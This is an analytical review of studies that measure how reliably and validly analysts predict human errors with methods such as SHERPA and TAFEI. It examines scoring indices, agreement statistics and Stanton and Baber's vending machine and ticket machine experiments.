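# Reliability and Validity of Human Error Prediction by Different Analysts

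## How analysts predict human error and how the predictions are scored

Human error identification (HEI) is the practice of predicting the errors that people could make in a task. Engineers and ergonomists apply it to cockpits, control rooms, chemical plants and everyday devices such as ticket machines. An analyst breaks the task into small steps and lists how a person could get each one wrong. Some of these predictions will be incorrect, and two analysts who look at the same task can write different lists. Since the 1990s, a fairly small group of researchers has tried to measure both problems. Their results matter to anyone who relies on such a list, including anyone who wants a person or a language model to check an AI system's plan for bad steps, meaning steps that would cause harm or defeat the goal if someone followed them as written.

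The idea behind error prediction dates back at least to the 1940s, when the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why pilots so often retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps after landing. He found that the designer had put two identical toggle switches side by side. *Error by design* (Stanton and Baber, 2002) recounts the case and Chapanis's verdict that "pilot error" was really "designer error". If a device's design makes particular errors likely, someone who knows the device and the task should be able to name them in advance.

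The central method in this literature is the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which D. E. Embrey presented at a nuclear power meeting in 1986. Some papers call it Predictive Human Error Analysis (PHEA). Methods derived from it are in regular use. British sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations must identify their critical tasks and analyse them for human failures. Henderson and Hunter, in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, trace most versions of that review back to SHERPA. In aviation, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), grew out of a study of the publications that followed the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. GAMA's working group had concluded that the industry still needed a method for analysing flight crew error.

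### One step through SHERPA

In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck* (2005), Harris, Stanton and colleagues applied the method to an automatic landing in an airliner they call Aircraft X. In one small part of that task, for example, the pilot has to slow the aircraft by dialling a new airspeed into the autopilot panel with a knob.

Analysts start with a hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which breaks the task into goals, sub-goals and single steps and gives the order in which people do them. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett uses the operation as the unit of analysis. An operation has a goal, an input that triggers it, an action that attains the goal and feedback that ends it. When a pilot reduces the airspeed, for example, the goal is the lower speed, the input is the point in the approach where the aircraft should slow, the action is turning the knob, and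 the feedback is the figure in the display. The analyst decides how finely to divide the task and, in Annett's account, keeps dividing until the source of a performance failure is clear. Harris and colleagues divided the landing into about 22 subtasks and numbered the turn of the knob as step 3.2.2.

Next the analyst puts each bottom-level step into one of five classes. The class determines which error modes, or general ways of failing, the analyst considers.

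| Class of step | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing a button | Too long or short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or much; misaligned; right direction on wrong object; wrong operation on right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong operation on wrong object |
| Retrieval | Reading a screen or manual | Information not obtained; wrong information obtained; retrieval incomplete |
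| Checking | Making a procedural check | Omitted; incomplete; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; mistimed; wrong check on wrong object |
| Selection | Choosing between alternatives | Omitted; wrong selection |
| Communication | Talking to another party | Information not communicated; wrong information communicated; communication incomplete |

Turning a knob is an action, so the analyst considers ten error modes for step 3.2.2 and decides whether each is credible. For Harris and colleagues, credible means only that "the analyst judges" the error "to be possible". For each credible error, the analyst describes what the person would do and what would result, notes the later or earlier step at which the person could recover (or "none"), rates the probability and the criticality as low, medium or high, and suggests a remedy. Low probability means the error hardly ever occurs,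 medium that it has occurred once or twice, and high that it occurs often.

Harris and colleagues print two rows for the step. In the first, the pilot turns the knob the wrong way and the aircraft speeds up instead of slowing down. The pilot can recover at step 3.2.1, and probability and criticality are both medium. The remedies are clearer labels and a sound that indicates whether the value is rising or falling. In the second row, the pilot makes the right movement on the wrong knob and enters the speed into the heading selector. The autopilot may then try to steer a course equal to the speed figure, which takes the aircraft off the glideslope, its descent path to the runway. Recovery is immediate, probability is medium and criticality is high. The remedies are better labels and more space between the knobs.

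The list of modes is fixed, but almost everything else in the table depends on the analyst's judgement. Among the other action modes for the same knob, "Omitted" seems credible, since a busy pilot may forget to set the speed. "Too little or much" would cover a pilot who stops turning ten knots early. "Misaligned" is harder to judge, because analysts will disagree about whether it applies to a knob and the method has no rule to settle the matter. The analyst also chooses the class of the step. An analyst who sees the step as a choice between the speed knob and the heading knob could classify it as a selection, which has only two modes, and would then never consider the wrong-way turn.

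Stanton and Baber (2002) say that judging whether an error is credible requires input from someone who knows the subject. They liken this judgment to the threshold an observer sets in signal detection theory, which describes how people tell faint signals from noise. An analyst with a low threshold marks nearly every error mode as credible and a strict one marks few, even if both have the same knowledge. In their experience, beginners prefer to be cautious and so predict many more errors than occur.

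In the validation studies, Harris and colleagues gave their analysts a finished hierarchical task analysis (HTA), as did Stanton and Baber. This removed disagreement over how to divide up the task, so the figures cover only the choice of error modes. A consultant who also has to write the HTA has more room for error.

### TAFEI and HET

Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI) also begins with an HTA. As Stanton and Baber describe the method in *Validating TAFEI* (2005), the analyst then draws a diagram of every state the device passes through between start and goal, with the possible exits from each, and marks which human action causes each change. The analyst next lists the states as the rows and columns of a matrix, where each cell stands for a move from one state to another. The analyst enters a dash if the device cannot make that move, an L (for legal) if the move is possible and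 brings the user nearer the goal, and an I (for illegal) if it is possible but leads off the path to the goal. The illegal moves are the predicted errors, and a designer would try to make them impossible. Stanton and Baber call TAFEI convergent because the device limits the candidate errors, and they call SHERPA divergent because it considers ten error modes for every action. TAFEI applies to a narrower range of tasks, however. It suits those with discrete steps and a clear boundary between user and machine, and most applications have involved one person and one device.

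The Human Error Template (HET) is closer to SHERPA. Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit*, developed it for aircraft flight decks in response to a certification rule. The analyst checks every step against the same twelve error modes, without first sorting the steps into classes. The modes are failure to execute, incomplete execution, wrong direction, wrong task, repeated task, wrong interface element, too early, too late, too much, too little, misread information, and other. The analyst describes each credible error and its outcome, and the step fails if the error's likelihood and consequences are both high. On the SHERPA grades above, dialling the speed into the heading knob has medium probability and high criticality, so that error would not fail the step. It would if the analyst rated its probability high, so a certification verdict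 can depend on a single choice between low, medium and high.

### The four outcomes and the sensitivity index

Scoring a list of predicted errors requires a criterion, which is a record of errors that people made in the same task. This record may come from watching users, from incident files or from asking the people who do the job. Each error that an analyst could have predicted then has one of four outcomes. A hit is in both the predictions and the criterion, a miss is only in the criterion, a false alarm is only in the predictions, and a correct rejection is in neither.

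Hits, misses and false alarms are easy to count. Correct rejections require some total number of errors that were open to prediction, and the researcher has to decide what that total is. For TAFEI, Stanton and Baber (2005) took the number of cells in the matrix and subtracted the other three counts. The four numbers go into the sensitivity index (SI):

SI = [H/(H+M) + 1 − FA/(FA+CR)] / 2

The first fraction is the hit rate, the share of real errors that the analyst predicted. The second is the false alarm rate, the share of non-errors that the analyst predicted anyway. The index is the average of the hit rate and one minus the false alarm rate. (Harris and colleagues at one point describe it as a mean of the hit and false alarm rates. Taken literally that would reward false alarms, but the formula they print is the one above.)

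Thirty-six novices who applied TAFEI to a vending machine averaged 4.3 hits, 4.7 misses, 1.5 false alarms and 67.5 correct rejections on their first attempt. Their hit rate was 4.3/9, or 0.478, and their false alarm rate was 1.5/69, or 0.022. The index is the average of the hit rate and one minus the false alarm rate, which is (0.478 + 0.978)/2, or 0.73. Stanton and Baber report the same value, in a table whose caption wrongly names SHERPA as the method. Every analyst was scored against the same 9 errors and 69 non-errors, so averaging the 36 individual indices gives the same result, apart from rounding.

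The number of observed error types is probably nine, although the text of the 2005 paper gives 11 and bases its hit rate of 39 percent on that number. The hits and misses add up only with nine, the 2002 paper reports nine, and the appendix to the 2005 paper marks nine of its twelve listed errors as observed. With nine, the novices' hit rate is 48 percent. If there had been 11, the same hits and false alarms would give an SI of about 0.68.

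Both papers by Stanton and Baber present SI as a value between 0 and 1, where higher is better. An SI of 0.73 can be misread as something like 73 percent, because predictions made without any knowledge score about 0.5 rather than 0. If an analyst ticks no cells, the hit rate and false alarm rate are both 0, and SI is (0 + 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. If an analyst ticks every cell, both rates are 1, and SI is (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5. An analyst who decides each cell by tossing a coin, fair or loaded, will on average tick the same share of errors as of non-errors, which also gives an SI of 0.5. To score 0, an analyst would have to miss every real error and predict everything else, which takes as much knowledge as a perfect score.

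In practice, the index runs from 0.5 to 1. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction. The TAFEI novices score 0.46 on this rescaled measure.

Correct rejections are the weak point of the formula because a researcher can increase their number without the analyst predicting any better. Suppose an analyst faces the same 9 errors and 69 non-errors and makes 26 predictions, with 6 hits and 20 false alarms. If the researcher then adds cells for errors so far-fetched that nobody would ever predict or make them, each one counts as a correct rejection.

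| List of predictions | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAFEI novices, average | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 67.5 | 0.73 |
| Blank sheet | 0 | 9 | 0 | 69 | 0.50 |
| Every cell ticked | 9 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Invented analyst | 6 | 3 | 20 | 49 | 0.69 |
| Same list, 69 idle cells more | 6 | 3 | 20 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Same list, 200 idle cells more | 6 | 3 | 20 | 249 | 0.80 |

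The invented analyst's list is the same in the last three rows, and 20 of its 26 predictions are false. Adding idle cells raises SI more when an analyst has made more false alarms. The TAFEI novices made very few, so even an unlimited number of idle cells would raise their SI only from 0.728 to 0.739.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A more detailed HTA adds cells, and so does a longer list of error modes if most of them do not fit most steps. Stanton and Baber describe their total as the number of cells in the matrix, which seems to include even moves that the machine makes impossible. In Harris and colleagues' tables, the four outcomes sum to 373 for nearly every individual analyst but to 240 for the analysts' combined list, so the individual and combined scores are based on different totals. SIs from different studies or methods are comparable only if their grids are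 alike, which they usually are not.

The formula also determines how many false alarms one hit can offset. With 9 errors and 69 non-errors, one more hit adds 1/18 (0.056) to SI and one more false alarm subtracts 1/138 (0.007), so a hit offsets nearly eight false alarms. A guess therefore raises SI on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds 9/78, or about 12 percent, which is the share of real errors in the grid. Harris and colleagues would probably accept this, since they argue that more false alarms are acceptable in a safety-critical industry if more hits come with them. Stanton and Baber worry that an analyst who raises too many false alarms will ruin the method's credibility. The disagreement depends on how much effort it takes to follow up a false alarm, which surely differs between a vending machine and a flight deck. SI doesn't account for that effort. It also ignores severity,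 so a misread flap position and a forgotten landing gear count the same, even though a SHERPA analyst grades every error by criticality.

A predicted error that was not observed counts as a false alarm, but it may be an error that nobody has made yet or that nobody saw. Stanton and Baber scored their analysts against 75 purchases from the vending machine. They defend that number with an earlier study of more than 300 ticket machine transactions, in which 90 percent of the error types appeared within the first 20 transactions and no new ones appeared after 75. That is a fair defence for common slips at a simple machine, but it gives little assurance about rare errors with grave results, which are a large part of what a safety review is for.

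### Validity, reliability and agreement

SI measures validity, which is how well predictions match the criterion. Test-retest reliability is how closely the same analyst's results match on two occasions. Inter-analyst agreement is how closely different analysts' error predictions match for the same task. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and papers sometimes report one when readers would want another.

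Studies usually report test-retest reliability as a correlation, r, across analysts between the first occasion and the second. Harris and colleagues left four weeks between occasions, and Stanton and Baber left one. Stanton and Baber (2005) correlated the SI scores, so a high r in their study means that the analysts who did well the first time also did well the second time, though their lists may have differed. Someone who predicts mostly coin errors in the first week and mostly button errors in the next, with equal numbers of hits and false alarms, gets the same SI twice. If every analyst's SI rises by the same amount, r is 1 even though every list has changed.

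Implausible cells that both analysts leave blank inflate the percentage agreement between them, which is the same problem that correct rejections cause. If two analysts each predict 6 errors on a grid of 78 cells and have 3 of them in common, they agree on those 3 cells and on the 69 that neither ticked. Their agreement is therefore 72 of 78, or 92 percent, even though they share only half of their predictions.

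Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p(o), with the agreement that would arise by chance, p(e), if each analyst ticked the same number of cells as before but at random:

kappa = [p(o) − p(e)] / [1 − p(e)]

Kappa is 0 when the analysts agree no more than chance would predict, 1 when they agree fully, and negative when they agree less than chance. In the example, each analyst ticks 6 of the 78 cells, about 0.077. The chance that both tick a given cell is 0.077 squared, the chance that both leave it blank is 0.923 squared, and the sum, p(e), is 0.858. The raw agreement is also 0.923, so kappa is (0.923 − 0.858)/(1 − 0.858), or 0.46. Doubling the grid by adding cells that neither analyst ticks raises the raw agreement to 96 percent and kappa to only 0.48. Padding therefore still affects kappa, though much less than it affects a plain percentage.

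Some of the original papers reverse standard terms. "Inter-analyst" ordinarily means between analysts, and "intra-analyst" means within one analyst over time. Stanton and Baber (2002) swap the two, using "intra-analyst reliability" for different analysts who judge the same problem and "inter-analyst reliability" for one analyst who judges it twice. Harris and colleagues use "intra-analyst" in the ordinary sense, but they call a miss a type I error and a false alarm a type II error, the reverse of statistical usage.

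Analysts can be consistent without being accurate, so reliability does not establish validity. An analyst who predicts no errors and hands in a blank sheet can do the same next month. Two such analysts agree on every cell, yet both score 0.5. A more realistic case is a team whose members all learned the same list of error modes from the same instructor. If no mode on the list brings a certain error to mind, all of them will miss it every time, and their agreement will look like a strength. Stanton and Baber quote a textbook of psychological testing to the effect that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. If an analyst's list changes a great deal from one week to the next, the different versions cannot all be close to the one record of what people did. That argument applies to a single analyst's list. Several analysts who disagree may still identify more errors together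 than any of them does alone.

Stanton and Baber (2002) wanted their field to hold its methods to the standards of psychological testing, where a test needs evidence of reliability and validity before it goes into wide use. Earlier assessments of human error identification (HEI) methods had relied on users' opinions, on whether a method looked as if it would work (face validity), and on how many people used it. Stanton and Baber distrusted all three. Users may be poor judges of what makes a method effective, and researchers may survey only a few, untypical users. A method can look as though it predicts errors and fail to do so, and people often pick a method because they already know it. The older validation studies also typically had only one to three assessors per method, and sometimes used rating scales when they could have counted errors.

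Stanton and Baber make a similar complaint about heuristic evaluation, a quick way of finding usability problems in which a few assessors check a product against a short list of principles. Its supporters claimed that five to eight assessors could uncover up to 80 percent of the problems. According to Stanton and Baber, this meant 80 percent of the problems found by the technique itself, or by an expert using the same technique. A method judged against its own results will tend to do well, so they insist on an outside record of errors, even though such records have problems of their own.

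Stanton (2016), in *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, examined the books on ergonomics methods published since the original call for such evidence and found very little change.

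## Experiments with newly trained analysts

Before Stanton's review, he and several co-authors had tried to supply some of the missing evidence in experiments with undergraduates and a confectionery vending machine. Stanton and Stevenage (1998) published the first experiment, on SHERPA. Stanton and Baber (2002) compared SHERPA with TAFEI, and Stanton and Baber (2005) reported the TAFEI results in more detail.

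The three papers probably share much of their data. The 2002 and 2005 papers describe the same comparison group of 24 women and 12 men aged 19 to 45, and both score predictions against 75 purchases of the same chocolate bar. Stanton and Baber also called their 2002 study the first reported study of people learning to use an HEI method, which would be odd if the 1998 SHERPA experiment was separate. It is safer to treat the papers as a single body of evidence, based on one machine, one record of errors and a little over a hundred students.

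### The machine and the training

Every student had to predict the errors that customers would make in the same scenario, in which a customer wants to buy a 24p Lion Bar from a vending machine, has only a 50p coin, and so is due change. Stanton and Baber wanted people who knew the task and the technology but were new to the method, so they chose a machine that all the students had used.

The observers watched the 75 purchases without telling the customers beforehand, and supplemented their observations with interviews. They recorded nine types of error, including pressing the wrong number, pushing the flap too early and leaving the change behind.

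All the students attended a two-hour lecture and video on human error. The lecturer explained the psychologist James Reason's three types of error. In a slip, the person means to take the right action but carries it out wrongly; in a lapse, the person's memory fails; and in a mistake, the person chooses the wrong action. The video compared everyday errors with those that led to the runway disaster at Tenerife in March 1977.

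The SHERPA and TAFEI students then had one more hour of training. They learned what an HTA is, went through the stages of their method with a worked example, and practised on a kettle. For the test, they received a finished HTA of the purchase and a form for their predictions. The TAFEI students also received a diagram of the machine's states, and the SHERPA students received a list of error modes.

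### Trained students against students without a method

The 36 students in the comparison group had only the lecture and the video before they wrote down the errors they expected. They averaged 2.8 hits out of nine and 1.8 false alarms, compared with 4.3 and 1.5 for the 36 TAFEI students on their first attempt. The difference in hits was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference in false alarms was not. If scored on the TAFEI grid, the comparison group would have an SI of about 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the TAFEI group. The SHERPA students also found more of the real errors than the comparison group.

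Stanton and Baber (2005) calculate both groups' hit rates from the doubtful total of 11 errors. If the total is nine, the comparison group's hit rate rises from 25 to 31 percent, and the TAFEI group's lead is slightly larger than they report.

It is less clear that the method caused this advantage. The TAFEI students had a chart listing each step of the purchase, while the comparison group had to remember the steps. An analyst who reads "pick up change" on a chart is more likely to think of a customer who walks off without it. Stanton and Baber believe that SHERPA and TAFEI work partly because they reduce how much the analyst has to remember, while leaving room for judgement. The HTA alone might do that. Adding a third group with the chart but no method would have tested this. The TAFEI students also had an extra hour of instruction and practice, which by itself may have made them more thorough.

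Stanton and Baber also use the result to argue against heuristic evaluation, the quick usability check described earlier. They call the usual set of ten or twelve heuristics "a poorly designed checklist". That may be fair, but their comparison group had Reason's classification of errors instead, which was written to explain errors and has no principles for judging a product. The experiment therefore shows that students with a method and a task chart do better than students with a lecture, but it does not compare TAFEI or SHERPA with heuristic evaluation as usability specialists practise it.

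### Why SHERPA raised more false alarms

Students using SHERPA in the 1998 experiment averaged 15.4 false alarms each, about ten times as many as those using TAFEI. Stanton and Baber put the false alarm rates at around 20 percent for SHERPA and about 3 percent for TAFEI.

Much of the gap comes from how each method generates candidate errors. When a student applies SHERPA's ten action modes to inserting a coin, the possible errors include inserting it too early, using the wrong coin, pushing it only halfway into the slot and forgetting it. All of these could happen, so a cautious student will select several, then go through the same ten modes for the next action. A TAFEI analyst considers which other states could follow when the machine is waiting for a coin. A simple machine has few states, and many of the errors on the SHERPA list would not change its state.

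TAFEI produced few false predictions in this experiment partly because the experimenters drew the diagram of the machine's states and gave it to the students, who only had to judge the moves between states. An analyst who has to draw the diagram could leave out a state, and so miss every error that leads to it, or could add states that the machine never enters. The 3 percent figure therefore applies to novices who work from a correct diagram drawn by someone else.

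Despite the difference in false alarms, the two methods had nearly the same SI in the first session, 0.76 for SHERPA and 0.73 for TAFEI. An SI of 0.76 and a false alarm rate of 20 percent imply that SHERPA had a hit rate of about 72 percent, or six to seven of the nine errors. The average SHERPA student thus made about 22 predictions, of which perhaps 30 percent were right, while the average TAFEI student made about six, of which roughly three quarters were right. These are estimates from rounded figures, but Stanton and Baber confirm that SHERPA gave more hits and more false alarms than TAFEI.

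With the SHERPA list, a designer learns of about two more real errors than with the other list, but has to look into about 14 more false ones.

### Practice and feedback

To test the effect of practice, the 36 TAFEI students analysed the vending machine three times, a week apart, and 25 students did three analyses with SHERPA.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA, SI | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
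| TAFEI, SI | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| TAFEI, hits out of nine | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| TAFEI, false alarms | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The students using TAFEI found about one more error in the second session than in the first, a statistically significant gain, but did not improve further after that. Their false alarms also rose, though not significantly. Scores for SHERPA fell slightly, so practice produced no visible improvement with that method.

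The TAFEI gain is hard to interpret because, after each analysis, the students had access to data on the errors that customers had made on the same machine. A week later they predicted errors for that machine again, so they could raise their scores by remembering the customers' errors, without getting better at TAFEI.

Stanton and Baber gave the students immediate feedback because training courses of the time did. They kept to one machine because, with a new machine each week, they could not have told whether a change in the scores came from learning or from an easier machine. But they could have given half the students one machine first and half another, and then swapped them. Without that swap, the experiment cannot separate skill with the method from knowledge of this machine's errors. Someone who reviews an unfamiliar device or plan has no record of what went wrong with it, so the first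 session is the better guide to how such a reviewer would do.

The students took surprisingly little from the answers, even though copying the record would have given them nine hits out of nine. An appendix to the 2005 paper lists twelve errors and how many of the 36 students predicted each one in each session.

| Error | Seen among customers | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
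| Fail to pick up change | Yes | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Press wrong character | Yes | 27 | 28 | 30 |
| Press wrong number | Yes | 25 | 27 | 28 |
| Fail to press character | Yes | 19 | 26 | 18 |
| Fail to turn handle | Yes | 19 | 12 | 15 |
| Fail to put coins in | Yes | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Put wrong coins in | Yes | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| Put in too little money | Yes | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Push flap too early | Yes | 1 | 11 | 14 |
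| Fail to pick up item | No | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Leave after inserting coins | No | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| Fail to press number | No | 9 | 10 | 2 |

The flap error shows the effect of feedback most clearly. Only one student predicted it in the first session, but eleven did after seeing the data. This increase accounts for ten of the group's net gain of 22 hits between the first and second sessions. However, 25 students still omitted the error a week after they could have read that customers made it. Customers also forgot to turn the handle, but predictions of this error fell from 19 to 12. More and more students predicted that customers would insert coins and walk away, although the observers never saw anyone do so.

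Stanton and Baber do not report how long the students had with the data or how closely they read it. These numbers are consistent with students only glancing at a results sheet, or with students trusting the method more than the record. Either way, the gain is so small that memory of the answers can explain all of it.

The gain from practice may be even smaller than it appears from the published averages. The hits in the appendix average 4.4 per student in the first session, 5.0 in the second and 4.9 in the third, while the paper's main table lists 4.3, 5.4 and 5.4. If the appendix is right, the SI in the later sessions was about 0.76, and practice with feedback raised it by 0.03 instead of 0.05 or 0.06. Stanton and Baber concede that their later hit rate of 49 percent might look relatively poor. Out of nine errors, the rate is 60 percent using the main table's hits, or 55 percent using the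 appendix's.

### Whether the same analyst repeats the result

Stanton and Baber (2002) report test-retest correlations for TAFEI of 0.46 between the first and second sessions, 0.36 between the first and third, and 0.67 between the second and third. The correlations for SHERPA ranged from 0.32 to 0.65. Stanton and Baber describe SHERPA as fairly reliable from the start, while TAFEI became more reliable later.

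A correlation of 0.46 means that the first score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the second (0.46 squared is 0.21), so first-week scores were of limited help in predicting who would do well the next week. With a correlation of 0.67, the first score accounts for 45 percent of the variation.

Stanton and Baber judged these figures differently in the two papers. In 2002 they called the correlations moderate by the standards of psychological testing and wished they had been higher. In 2005 they found the 0.67 "perfectly acceptable". Baber and Young (2022), who had both worked with Stanton on experiments of this kind, still describe the expectation of acceptable reliability as normal in occupational psychology but somewhat alien to ergonomics. In *Making ergonomics accountable*, they say they think the field has much left to do.

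The feedback affects these correlations too. Some students presumably studied the observed errors after the first session and others ignored them, which would change the students' ranking between the first and second sessions and lower the correlation. Students who remembered the errors in the second session would tend to remember them in the third, which would raise the correlation between those two. The best retest figure for TAFEI may therefore partly measure how well the students recalled the answers. A retest with no feedback, after a gap long enough for students to forget their first list, would have been more informative.

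The correlations compare only scores, but the appendix shows roughly how much the students' lists of predicted errors changed. Between the second and third sessions, the average SI hardly changed and the correlation was at its highest. In the same week, the number of students who predicted a forgotten character press fell from 26 to 18, although customers did make that error. The number who predicted a forgotten number press fell from ten to two. Across all twelve errors, students added or dropped at least 39 predictions, a little over one per student, on lists of about six errors each. The true number is probably larger, because one student's addition cancels another's deletion in these totals.

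### How far the 36 students agreed

Stanton and Baber do not report how closely different analysts' predictions agreed, but their appendix gives the data needed to calculate this. Kappa can be extended from two analysts to any number by comparing every possible pair. The 36 students form 630 pairs. In the first session, 27 students predicted that a customer would press the wrong character and nine did not. Both students predicted the error in 351 pairs and neither did in 36, so 387 of the 630 pairs agreed, or 61 percent.

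Averaged over the twelve errors, the agreement is 59.5 percent. The students ticked 190 of the 432 boxes they could have ticked (twelve errors times 36 students), which is 44 percent. Two people who ticked boxes at random at that rate would agree 50.7 percent of the time, since 0.44 squared plus 0.56 squared is 0.507. This gives

kappa = (0.595 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.18

The same calculation gives 0.14 for the second session and 0.16 for the third. These values are very low. In the first session, the average student named 5.3 of the twelve errors, and two students shared about 2.8 of these on average. If they had picked the same number at random from the twelve, they would have shared about 2.3.

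Even this agreement came partly from a shared mistake. In the first session, 35 of the 36 students wrongly left out the flap error. Without the flap error, kappa for that session drops to 0.12. The forgotten number press, which 34 students correctly left out, also raised the third session's figure considerably.

The result depends on which errors are included in the calculation. The twelve in the appendix are ones that at least some students took seriously. The TAFEI grid has 78 cells, and the students agreed almost completely in leaving most of the other 66 blank. The appendix does not show where the remaining false alarms fell, but if each fell in a different one of those 66 cells, kappa for the whole grid would be 0.44, 0.46 and 0.43 in the three sessions. This agreement is respectable, but most of it comes from students leaving blank the moves that hardly anyone would consider.

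Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The higher one measures how well the students could tell plausible errors from absurd ones, which they did to a fair degree. The lower one measures whether they agreed about which plausible errors would occur. It seems the more relevant figure, because a designer mostly needs that second kind of judgement from an analyst. It stays low in all three sessions, although it rests on only twelve errors and a single error can shift it noticeably, as the flap does.

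Agreement also did not rise with practice. The average score did, so the students must have improved by adding different errors to their predictions. All 36 had the same lecture, hour of training, HTA and diagram, and after the first session they could all consult the same list of observed errors. If everyone had used that list, their predictions would have converged on it.

### Novices with a car radio

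*What price ergonomics?* (Stanton and Young, *Nature*, 1999) tested SHERPA and nine other ergonomics methods on a car radio-cassette machine. Stanton and Young trained eight people in each method and compared the predictions with the behaviour of 30 people who used the machine.

SHERPA did worse here, with a retest reliability of 0.392 and a validity of 0.238. The validity figure is phi, a correlation for yes-or-no data, which is 0 when predictions and events are unrelated. Given how many errors the analysts predicted and how many occurred, the highest phi SHERPA could have reached was 0.922. Phi is not on the same scale as SI, but converting the vending machine averages gives a phi of roughly 0.55 for the TAFEI students in their first session and, from the estimates above, somewhere near 0.37 for the SHERPA students. SHERPA's validity when used by novices was therefore perhaps a third lower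 for the radio than for the vending machine.

| Method | Retest reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | 0.392 | 0.238 |
| Checklists | 0.307 | 0.206 |
| Hierarchical task analysis | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Heuristics | 0.471 | 0.087 |
| Interviews | 0.449 | −0.112 |
| Observation of errors | 0.890 | −0.141 |

SHERPA still had the highest validity of these methods and was clearly more valid than heuristics, which supports the vending machine result on a second device. Its lead over an ordinary checklist was small, though, and with eight analysts per method it could easily be due to chance. Heuristics gave more repeatable but less valid results than SHERPA. This contrast was most extreme for the observers, whose results were highly repeatable but predicted errors slightly worse than chance.

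Stanton and Young's results leave out TAFEI because more than half of the trainees failed to finish their TAFEI analysis of the radio in the time allowed, which left too little to score. The constraint that kept false alarms down on the vending machine makes the analysis slower on a device with many functions, because the analyst has to work through many more states. The experimenters had already drawn the states for the vending machine.

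Stanton and Young also estimate the financial value of a method's accuracy. They multiply its validity by the extra money a good design would earn over an average one, then subtract the cost of the assessment. In their software example, the good design earns an extra $500,000 a year and the assessment costs $100,000. SHERPA, with a validity of 0.238, would return a net $19,000 in the first year. The keystroke level model, which predicts how long a task takes, had a validity of 0.769 and would return $284,500. The formula is crude because it treats a correlation as the share of the benefit that a firm collects. It also leaves out safety, where the harm from a missed error may far outweigh the cost of any assessment. But it shows that a method with low validity may barely recover its cost.

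### The reply that experts do better

Stanton and his colleagues consistently attribute these modest figures to the analysts' inexperience. Stanton and Baber (2002) suggest that it may explain the moderate retest correlations, and they point to much higher values for expert users in an earlier study of a ticket machine. In 2005 they added that using most ergonomics methods successfully takes some craft skill. They think that experts can analyse complex systems and novices can analyse simple ones, but they doubt that a novice could analyse a complex system successfully. They cite Stanton and Young (2003), *Giving ergonomics away?*, a paper on novices who apply ergonomics methods, for the idea that expertise and complexity interact.

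The argument is plausible, because three hours of training may be too little for a fair test of a method. The car radio results also fit the claim that novices become less accurate as the device gets harder.

But one of Stanton and Baber's own comparisons weakens it. They report that by the third session the TAFEI students' SI on the vending machine matched the experts' SI on the ticket machine, although the students were less reliable. If so, either expertise adds little to validity after some practice, or the vending machine was so easy and the feedback so helpful that the two groups' scores cannot be compared. The second explanation seems more likely, and if it is right, the third-session scores are also weak evidence of how novices would do elsewhere.

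The students already had knowledge of the domain, since they all knew how to buy chocolate from a machine. Stanton and Baber think an analyst is unlikely to do well without both knowledge of the domain and skill with the method. A newly trained analyst in a chemical plant or on a flight deck may lack both. No experiment in this group gave the same device to experts and novices, so the size of the benefit from experience is unknown. The comparison with the ticket machine doesn't isolate that benefit, because the analysts, the device and the record of errors all differ.

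## Predictions compared with observed use, recorded errors and accidents

Baber and Stanton (1996), in *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, examined whether designers could use TAFEI or SHERPA (which they call PHEA) instead of watching people use a product. The two researchers, who had developed TAFEI, served as the expert analysts. They applied both methods to London Underground ticket machines and checked the predictions against a record of more than 300 purchases. They concluded that the predictions compared well with the errors people made, and that the methods took far less time than observation to reach a similar level of performance.

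### Two accounts of the ticket machine result

The match is hard to judge because the two researchers later described it in two ways. In *Task Analysis for Error Identification*, Baber and Stanton report that customers made 15 types of error, of which they had predicted 12 with SHERPA and ten with TAFEI. But in their 2002 paper, Stanton and Baber write that nine of the 12 SHERPA types occurred, and all ten of the TAFEI types. If three of the 15 types never occurred, 15 must be the number of possible types listed, and customers made between ten and 12 of them.

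| | SHERPA hit rate | TAFEI hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| If customers made all 15 types | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| If customers made 10 to 12 of the 15 | 75 to 90% | 83 to 100% |

The two accounts disagree on whether SHERPA or TAFEI found more errors. One clue favours the higher total, 15 errors. The 2005 vending machine paper reports that the students' final SI with TAFEI, 0.79, was level with the experts'. Ten hits out of 15 with no false alarms would give an SI of 0.83, which is close, while ten out of 12 would give 0.92. But this does not explain the three SHERPA predictions that never came true. The 2002 account does report false alarms, three for SHERPA and none for TAFEI, which is the same pattern as among the students.

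The claim about time also needs some qualification, because 90% of the error types appeared within the first 20 purchases. If 300 purchases took 48 hours, as Baber and Stanton report, 20 purchases took a little over three hours. The 2002 paper gives 24 hours for the 300 purchases, which would halve that estimate. One morning of observation would therefore have revealed most of the error types, and possibly more than either method predicted.

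Prediction has the advantage of not needing a finished machine. Baber and Parker used TAFEI and field studies to evaluate the Underground's button-operated machines, and proposed a design with fewer options at each state. This led to a touch-screen machine, and its designers used TAFEI to model how passengers would interact with it before it was built. Baber and Stanton defend TAFEI despite the errors it misses. They think a partial list is useful because nobody can list every error people might make, and they intend the method as a rough check on a design before user trials.

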